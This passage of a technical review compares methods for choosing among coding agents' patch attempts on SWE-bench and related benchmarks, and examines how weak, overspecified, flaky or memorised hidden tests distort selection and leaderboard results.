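Some patches that pass the hidden tests also get low rubric scores. Even the human fixes averaged only 0.82, mostly because the rubrics were too strict about where the edits should go. On a sample of 100 tasks, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 review cases in which a patch passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7. It classed 54% of the failed rubric items as useful, usually because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case, and the other 46% as redundant, too specific or mistaken. The benchmark counts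 every patch that passes the hidden tests as correct, so a selector does not score higher by using the useful items to choose between two passing patches.

### Predicting what a test run would report

In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose among eight attempts with a simulator called SWE-World, which reads a patch and predicts the report a test run would produce, ending with a verdict of 1 or 0. The selector generates three reports for each patch, averages their verdicts and submits the patch with the highest average, breaking ties at random. The selected patches solved 70.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 61.4% for a single attempt and 76.2% for perfect selection, so the selector recovered 64% of the possible gain.

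That result doesn't show how well a model can choose without the hidden tests, because the simulator is given them. Its inputs include the agent's patch, the code of the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, and the human fix (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-World*). A developer with a new bug has neither the tests nor the fix. Someone who had the tests could run them, so the simulator is mainly useful for training agents without setting up thousands of working environments.

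Sun and colleagues also compared the simulator with verifiers that had no access to the tests. With eight attempts per task from another agent, the simulator raised the share of tasks solved from 55.0% to 68.2%. R2E-Gym's reading verifier reached 59.4% on the same attempts, and a verifier from the OpenHands project reached 59.6%. The verifiers were also trained differently, so access to the tests may not explain the whole difference.

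The simulator makes many mistakes even with the tests in its prompt. Song and colleagues report that it accepts 71.40% of correct patches (its recall). In their text, its accuracy is 77.59% and 71.64% of the patches it accepts are correct (its precision), but their table swaps these two figures.

The three measures are related, so it is possible to check which version is plausible. If q is the share of judged attempts that are correct, P is precision and R is recall, then

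accuracy = 1 − q + qR(2 − 1/P).

The table's version gives q = 57.6%, and the text's gives 39.4%. The table's value is closer to the solve rate of Song and colleagues' agent, which was 57.8% before reinforcement learning and 61.4% after it, so the table's accuracy of 71.64% is probably correct. By the table's figures, the simulator rejected 29% of the correct patches and accepted 28% of the wrong ones.

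Models are more accurate when they reason first. In Sun and colleagues' experiments with a smaller training set, a simulator that reasoned through the code before writing its report was 71.2% accurate, compared with 57.8% for one that wrote the report directly.

### Scores without ties

A model that rates attempts on a short scale often gives two of them the same rating. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* avoids this by using the probabilities behind the rating. Suppose a judge rates two patches from 1 to 5, with these probabilities:

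| | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely rating | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 4 | 4.2 |
| Patch 2 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 4 | 3.8 |

The most likely ratings tie, but the expected rating is higher for patch 1. The expected rating is the sum of each possible rating multiplied by its probability. The full method uses a 20-point scale and shows the judge two trajectories at a time. The judge rates them separately on whether they meet the requirements, whether the output is right and whether the logs show errors. The method repeats this eight times and averages all the expected ratings.

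The tie rates come from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, rather than from bug fixes. When the judge used its most likely rating, 26.7% of pairs tied with one evaluation and 5.5% tied when the researchers averaged 16 evaluations. Expected ratings never tied, and they ranked the correct attempt higher in 74.7% of pairs with one evaluation and 77.5% with 16.

In 100 evaluations of one pair of attempts at speeding up a database query, the judge using the five-point scale preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. Breaking those ties at random would give about 56 correct choices. Comparing expected ratings on the 20-point scale, calculated from the model's probabilities for each rating, gave 77. The probabilities therefore contained information that the printed rating lost, though this method still chose the wrong attempt 23 times.

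Comparing every pair becomes expensive in large pools, so the researchers use what they call a pivot tournament:

1. They arrange the attempts in a random ring and compare each with its neighbours. Every attempt appears once in first place in the prompt and once in second, which offsets any preference for one position.
2. The m attempts with the best results become pivots.
3. They compare every other attempt with each pivot, and the pivots with one another.

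Each comparison divides one point between two attempts. If their average ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are R₁ and R₂, the first attempt gets 1/(1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂))) and the second gets the rest. The attempt with the highest average share wins. With two pivots, choosing among 16 attempts takes 45 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

The SWE-bench pool had only three attempts per task, one from each of three models, so the ring already covered every pair and the tournament did not reduce the number of comparisons. The judge, the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, recovered only 25% of the possible gain. Always submitting the patch from the best of the three models would have achieved a third of the gain. On Terminal-Bench, where all five attempts came from GPT-5.5, selection raised the score from 83.1% to 86.5%, recovering 38% of the possible gain.

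### The method on another pool

Zou and colleagues used the same method as a baseline for their own system. They had it choose among three attempts by a single agent, with these results on the 500 tasks:

| Agent | Single attempt | Selected | Perfect selection | Recovery | Cost (one attempt = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.47% | 75.85% | 82.20% | 6% | 3.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.60% | 74.30% | 80.60% | 21% | 4.19 |

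The gain is about two tasks with MiniMax-M2.7, which is well within the reported variation of ±0.87 points, and eight or nine tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Judging three DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempts cost more than making a fourth.

Two differences from the original experiment could have lowered recovery, and this replication can't separate their effects. First, the three attempts came from one agent instead of three different models, so they probably resemble each other more, and there is no best model for the selector to favour. Second, Zou and colleagues used the agent's own model as the judge instead of Gemini 2.5 Flash. If that model misinterpreted the bug report when writing the patch, it may make the same mistake when judging.

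A model can sometimes judge its own patches fairly well. In Sunkaraneni and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 nano recovered about 75% of the possible gain on its own attempts, whereas Qwen3.6-27B recovered much less. Results differ so much between models that a developer can't assume a judge will work on a new agent without testing it.

### An agent that gathers evidence

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* that a score leaves no record of what the judge checked, and that competing attempts get nearly the same score. They used *LLM-as-a-Verifier* to score five attempts at each of 36 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks on which some attempts had passed and others had failed. Of the 180 scores, 139 were between 0.45 and 0.55. The median gap between the two highest scores on a task was 0.049.

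The small gaps are weaker evidence than they look. All 180 scores lay between 0.346 and 0.625, which suggests that they are average shares from the tournament. The ratings behind those shares run from 0 to 1, so each comparison gives an attempt between 0.27 and 0.73 of a point, and the average in any pool is close to 0.5. The formula therefore keeps the scores close together. The test also used ratings that the model wrote as text, not the token probabilities that the method was designed for.

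A better test is how often each method picks a passing attempt. Sun and colleagues propose an alternative in which a model first works out from the task statement the requirements an acceptable result must meet, without seeing the attempt or the agent's account of it. Other models propose checks, run them in a copy of the environment that the attempt left behind, and review the results. An ordinary program then gives one of five verdicts, from "verified" down to "refuted". A check that couldn't run never counts as a pass.

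This system chose correctly on 30 of the 36 tasks, compared with 24 for *LLM-as-a-Verifier* with the same underlying model. The lead is less clear than these numbers suggest:

- The version of *LLM-as-a-Verifier* that uses token probabilities, with a different model as judge, chose correctly on about 28.
- A task counted as solved if any of the top-ranked attempts had passed. Five verdicts produce ties more easily than a continuous score, so this rule probably favoured the new system.
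- The new system runs code, so its lead isn't evidence about reading alone.

The six failures had three causes, each affecting two tasks. On two tasks, the system verified a failing attempt because its checks relied on files the agent had left behind. On two others, it refuted the only passing attempt because it read a clause of the task too literally. On the last two, it couldn't run the checks that mattered, in one case because they required an image-segmentation model that wouldn't run in its test environment. Gathering more evidence would help with the last two, but when the system read a clause too literally, it misunderstood the task, and a selector that only reads patches can make the same mistake.

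### A verifier that explains its verdict

In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to read a trajectory, write an analysis and then answer YES or NO. They used GPT-5.5 to compare successful and failed attempts at the same task and explain what made the difference. They trained the model on 10,390 trajectories with these explanations, and then by reinforcement learning on about ten times as many without them. The reward was +1 for a correct verdict and −1 otherwise.

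On 43,445 attempts at new tasks, accuracy rose from 57% for the original model to 66% after the explanations and 78% after reinforcement learning. But 66% of those attempts had succeeded, so a verifier that always answered YES would also score 66%. The original model came close to doing that, rejecting only 51 of the 14,704 failed attempts, and many of its answers were in an unusable format.

The final model accepts 85% of successful attempts and 36% of failed ones. If 30% of attempts are correct, Iyengar's formula gives this model a precision ceiling of 50%. The same formula gave 56% to 67% for the generated tests in *SWEPatchTest*, although those tests came from much stronger models and different tasks.

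Accuracy also varied with the source of the tasks. It was 82% on SWE-smith tasks but 62% on R2E-Gym tasks, where always answering YES would have scored 68%. Every trajectory came from the same agent model and scaffold, so the results may not carry over to other agents. Hu and Chong tested only YES-or-NO classification. Choosing one attempt from a pool would require a finer score, perhaps an average over repeated verdicts.

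### Results on SWE-bench Verified

The table below lists this section's selection results. These results can't be used to rank the methods, because the pools differ in size, in the agents that generated the attempts, and in how strong the judge was compared with the agent. SWE-RM's rows have no recovery value because it can't be calculated without a pass@32 for the same attempts.

| Selector | Pool | pass@1 | best@k | pass@k | Recovery |
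|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RM | 32 attempts, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 51.6% | 62.0% | – | – |
| SWE-RM | 32 attempts, Qwen3-Coder-Max | 67.0% | 74.6% | – | – |
| Rubric by Sonnet 4.5 | 16 attempts, Qwen3-32B | 22.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% | 62% |
| Rubric by Sonnet 4.5 | 16 attempts, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 56% |
| Simulated hidden tests | 8 attempts, SWE-Master | 61.4% | 70.8% | 76.2% | 64% |
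| *LLM-as-a-Verifier* | 3 attempts, one from each of three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| Same method, run by Zou and colleagues | 3 attempts, MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.47% | 75.85% | 82.20% | 6% |
| Same method, run by Zou and colleagues | 3 attempts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.60% | 74.30% | 80.60% | 21% |

The simulated tests are a separate category because no selector has access to the hidden tests for a new bug. The recoveries in the last three rows are imprecise. On MiniMax-M2.7's attempts, perfect selection would solve only about 34 more tasks than a single attempt, so each task won or lost changes recovery by about three points.

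## Whether the hidden tests are a sound standard

The hidden tests determine both whether a pool contains a correct patch and whether the selector picked one, so every recovery figure depends on them. Some accept wrong patches, and others reject valid ones because they require details missing from the bug report. A few give different results for the same patch on different runs.

### What each defect does to the gap

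Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p per attempt, and the hidden tests accept a share w of its wrong patches. The measured pass@k is then too high by

(1 − p)^k × (1 − (1 − w)^k).

The first factor is the chance that all k attempts are wrong, and the second is the chance that the tests accept at least one of them.

| True success rate per attempt | Wrong patches accepted | Error in pass@1 | Error in pass@8 |
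|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 3 points | 22 points |
| 5% | 3% | 3 points | 14 points |
| 50% | 3% | 1.5 points | 0.1 points |
| 0% | 90% | 90 points | 100 points |

Weak tests therefore widen the gap between pass@k and the accuracy of the selected attempt mainly on hard tasks where a wrong patch occasionally passes. On easier tasks, the pool of attempts nearly always contains a correct patch.

We shouldn't expect a selector to recover this extra headroom. If all eight patches are wrong and the tests happen to accept one, a selector that judges correctness accurately has no basis for picking that one. Suppose 100 of 500 tasks are like the first row of the table. Pass@8 would count about 22 of them as solved and a random pick about three, so the selection gap would include about 19 tasks with no correct patch to choose. For comparison, the Kozuchi selector's entire gap was 34 tasks.

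Overspecified tests, which require unstated details, can also create a gap. Suppose all eight attempts fix a bug, but the tests require a particular error message that each attempt has a 20% chance of using. Pass@1 is 20% and pass@8 is 83%. A selector with no hint about the message can't expect to beat 20%, so the measured gap is 63 points even though every patch fixes the bug. If the agent would never guess the message, every attempt fails and the task is counted as having no correct patch. The same defect can therefore look like poor selection or a lack of correct patches, depending on how easy the detail is to guess.

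Flaky tests, whose results vary between runs, create a gap between pass@1 and pass@k even when the patches are identical. If an agent always fixes a bug but the tests fail at random in 10% of runs, pass@1 is 90% and pass@8 is almost 100%, and no selector can close that gap.

### Wrong patches that pass

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. The researchers ran these tests on the human fixes and on leaderboard patches that had passed the original tests. When a patch and the human fix gave different results, two of the researchers checked the case by hand. In one task, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn had to handle missing data. The original test removed the same rows from both variables. One system's patch passed that test but raised an error when only one variable had missing values.

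"UTBoost: Rigorous Evaluation of Coding Agents on SWE-Bench" reports weak tests on 23 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks and 26 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. On those 26 tasks, 92 of the 584 passing patches were wrong. The paper also reports faults in the log parser, which sometimes recorded a test's description as its name. Correcting both problems exposed 345 wrong patches across the two benchmarks and changed 11 of 45 ranks on SWE-bench Verified.

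*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project with the same lead author, found far more. It used GPT-5 to write tests in two stages. The model first wrote tests for code that was related to the human fix but that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote plausible but faulty variants of the fix and added tests to catch any that still passed.

The researchers applied the new tests to 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 systems on SWE-bench Verified. The tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), spread across 251 of the 500 tasks. The average score fell by 14.6 points, and the leading system's fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The tests from *UTBoost* rejected only 105 of the same patches.

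On each affected task, an average of nearly nine of the 30 systems had patches rejected, so many systems often make mistakes that the same weak test misses. In one Django task, the code passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The human fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and still passed, because the original test tried only text passwords. On a task like this, weak tests raise pass@1 a lot. If even one attempt in a pool includes the conversion, the true headroom is larger than the measured headroom. Better tests could therefore widen the gap on some tasks and narrow it on others.

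The 19.8% figure also depends on whether the new tests are fair. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where the new tests required details specific to the human fix. They corrected those tests. Excluding those 53 tasks lowers the share of rejected patches to 15.2%. Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. For example, the Django issue asks for a change in how the password is passed, and a developer might not think of numeric passwords. But when two of the researchers classified 100 rejected patches, they attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

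### Passing through a poor process

A selector that reads trajectories might notice that an attempt passed by luck. In *AgentLens*, researchers from Microsoft and the University of Illinois looked for such cases among attempts by eight models on SWE-bench Verified. For each of 47 tasks, they merged several successful attempts into a map of known routes to a solution. They scored every attempt on how well it matched the map and whether exploring, editing and testing came in a sensible order. They never scored an attempt against a map that included it.

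Of 1,136 passing attempts, 122 (10.7%) scored low enough for the researchers to call them "Lucky Passes":

| Type of Lucky Pass | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Repeated trial and error | 42 |
| Incomplete fix, attributed to gaps in the tests | 41 |
| Short attempt with no checking | 19 |
| Valid but unusual route | 15 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 |

A selector should avoid an incomplete fix even if it passes the hidden tests, because it is a bad choice for a developer. But a patch that took 40 clumsy steps may be as good as one that took ten, and a selector that penalised unusual approaches would reject some valid solutions. A selector should instead use the process as evidence of whether the patch is correct. An attempt that never ran a test deserves more suspicion than one that did, but a selector shouldn't choose a doubtful patch over a sound one because its trajectory was tidier.

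The evidence from process is only moderate. The score separated passing from failing attempts with an AUC of 0.766, pooled across tasks. Computing the score also requires several successful attempts at the same task, which a selector can't identify in advance for a new bug. The researchers assigned the types from automatic measurements of the trajectories, so stronger tests would be needed to confirm that the 41 "incomplete" patches are wrong.

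### Valid patches that fail

OpenAI based part of its case against SWE-bench Verified on 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests enforced a particular implementation. One issue asks the code checker pylint to show type hints in its diagrams, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A patch without a function of that name fails at once.
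- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour outside the issue. One SymPy fix repaired three bugs, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The audit covered only hard tasks, so its 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That 59.4% amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for such faults. Both models read each issue and its fail-to-pass tests and judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task counted as overspecified only if both models thought some such fix would fail. On held-out tasks with known answers, the pair identified 89% of the overspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

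The pair flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The top 30 systems solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the rest. The pair flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 solved. The tests may have rejected valid patches for some of these tasks, which weakens the case that correct patches are missing.

To check, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests on flagged tasks. Each loosened test still had to fail on the unrepaired code and pass on both the human fix and patches that had passed before. Of the 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, 61% passed when regraded.

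Loosening any test will let more patches through, so Aggarwal and Hu also forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. On these tasks, 29% of the failed patches then passed, mostly on five tasks. On four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. In a fairer comparison, the model worked without the judges' findings and could decline to change anything. It declined on every unflagged task, while 49% of the failed patches on flagged tasks passed. This comparison is not fully independent, because the same model had been one of the judges.

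If all the newly passing patches were correct, each of the 30 systems would gain 33 to 60 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper limit, since a loosened test can also accept wrong results. One pylint test, for example, now accepts any absolute path containing the name pylint, including wrong ones such as `/tmp/pylint`.

The two corrections move scores in opposite directions, but they are compatible because *SWE-ABS* concerns patches that passed and Aggarwal and Hu's study concerns patches that failed. A benchmark can both accept many wrong patches and reject many valid ones.

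### Verdicts that change between runs

When Brown and colleagues made 250 attempts per task, they found flaky tests on 34 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite (11.3%). On 30 of the 34, even the human fix sometimes failed. In other cases, the patch caused the inconsistent results. Two tasks involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, and patches that didn't sort the items passed on some runs and failed on others.

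For tasks with flaky tests, the researchers ran the tests 11 times on each patch and took the majority verdict. This matters when there are many attempts per task. If each wrong patch has a 10% chance of passing a flaky test, a task with 250 wrong patches will almost certainly look solved when each patch is tested once. With a majority of 11 runs, each patch has about a 0.03% chance of passing, and the chance that the task looks solved falls to about 7%.

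Flakiness seems to be a smaller problem on SWE-bench Verified. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) repeated 1,929 recorded evaluations from the archive of a self-improving agent, all on tasks from three repositories. Only two evaluations, both on the same task, had different verdicts across three identical runs. Another 23 had the same verdict in all three runs, but it differed from the recorded one. Some of these evaluations included tests that needed internet access, which the reruns lacked, and others were on a task whose list of required tests had changed.

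Rebuilding the software environments changed 16 verdicts, or 0.8%. The best version of the agent kept its lead of 13 tasks out of 200. But 0.8% of SWE-bench Verified is four tasks, about the gap between some selectors.

### Fixes that models remember

OpenAI also argued that the tasks were contaminated, meaning that models had seen them and their solutions in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task over as many as 15 turns. Each of the three reproduced the human fix or exact task details for some of the tasks.

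In one case, Gemini 3 Flash was given only the label of the task for Django's username bug, and it produced the new pattern, `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`, and the correct line numbers. Grosse's bug report had proposed replacing `^` with `\A`, which the human fix did not do, so the model's answer was closer to the fix than the report was.

GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't specified in the issue. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from around Django 4.1, where it first appeared. OpenAI did not estimate how much of any model's score comes from memory.

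Memory can widen or eliminate the gap between pass@1 and pass@8. If an agent recalls the required detail in 10% of its attempts, a task it couldn't otherwise pass has a pass@8 of 57%. If it recalls the fix every time, all eight attempts pass, so pass@8 is no higher than pass@1.

A selector can also benefit from earlier exposure to the benchmark. A judge that has seen the human fix may prefer the patch with `edit_only`, even though the issue gives no reason to. A model that writes tests may reproduce hidden tests it has seen. In both cases, recovery rises on the benchmark but wouldn't on a new bug. Training a selector on other repositories, as Han and colleagues did, doesn't remove what the underlying model has already learned.

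To separate memory from inference, Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models to supply the unstated details from the issue, with and without the repository, and comparing models released at different times. A similar test for selectors would compare recovery on old bugs with recovery on bugs reported after the judge's training ended.

### What newer benchmarks change

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026. It has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI found fewer signs of memorisation there, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

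Pro's tests are no better, however. On a sample of 150 Pro tasks, the tests that Yu and colleagues generated for *SWE-ABS* lowered the average score by 16.5 points. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35% of the public tasks as overspecified, but the pair couldn't measure how many flags were wrong because they had no set of Pro tasks known to be sound.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An audit by engineers found 249 broken tasks, and one led by AI agents found 200. By then, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, perhaps through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory.

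*SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, which Aggarwal and Hu used in their validation, revises 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. The benchmark's maintainers released their own second version in September 2026. The grading environment can also cause valid patches to fail. Ding and colleagues graded patches offline, with only the software dependencies that the human fix needs, on a few tasks chosen because that fix updates a dependency. Six of 15 previously accepted patches failed, and all six passed once their own dependencies were available.

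Another approach is to write new tasks instead of taking them from public code. *DeltaSelect* (2026) describes one such benchmark, DeepSWE (distinct from the agent DeepSWE-Preview), which runs four trials per task. Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five. Repeated trials let readers estimate pass@1 and pass@k from published results, but best@k also requires running a selector on the attempts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* ran one on Terminal-Bench, but results on command-line tasks can't confirm the recoveries found on bug fixes.

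### Whether the ranking of selectors survives

Researchers who compare selectors can reply that all of them face the same flawed tests. Suppose a selector picks a truly correct patch on a share s of tasks, and the hidden tests accept a share T of the correct picks and a share F of the wrong ones. Its measured success rate is

sT + (1 − s)F = F + s(T − F).

If T and F are the same for every selector and T is larger than F, the better selector still scores higher, but its measured lead is smaller than its true lead. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.2, a true lead of five points is measured as 3.5 points. Recovery can change more, because defects in the tests also affect pass@k.

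The reply fails when selectors differ in the kinds of mistake they make. In this invented example with 100 tasks, the tests accept every correct patch but miss some incomplete ones:

| Selector | Truly correct picks | Wrong picks that pass | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests unusual cases | 70 | 3 | 73% |
| Picks the shortest patch | 65 | 12 | 77% |

The shortest-patch rule wins because its mistakes are the kind that weak tests miss. Trained verifiers could have a similar advantage. SWE-Gym's verifier, for instance, was trained on the results of repository tests, so it may have learned to favour patches that pass such tests whether or not they are correct. A judge that has memorized the human fixes would also have an advantage on overspecified tasks.

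Test defects can affect some leaderboard entries more than others, although these entries are whole systems. Under the stricter tests from *SWE-ABS*, the leading system lost 16.6 points and fell to fifth, while the second lost 12.0 and moved up to first. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.82, where 1 would mean no change. If every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests counted as correct, 28 of the 30 systems would change rank.

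One selector's lead of a few points over another could therefore disappear or reverse under better tests. Researchers can check this without generating new attempts by using both the stricter and the loosened tests to regrade the patches each selector chose.
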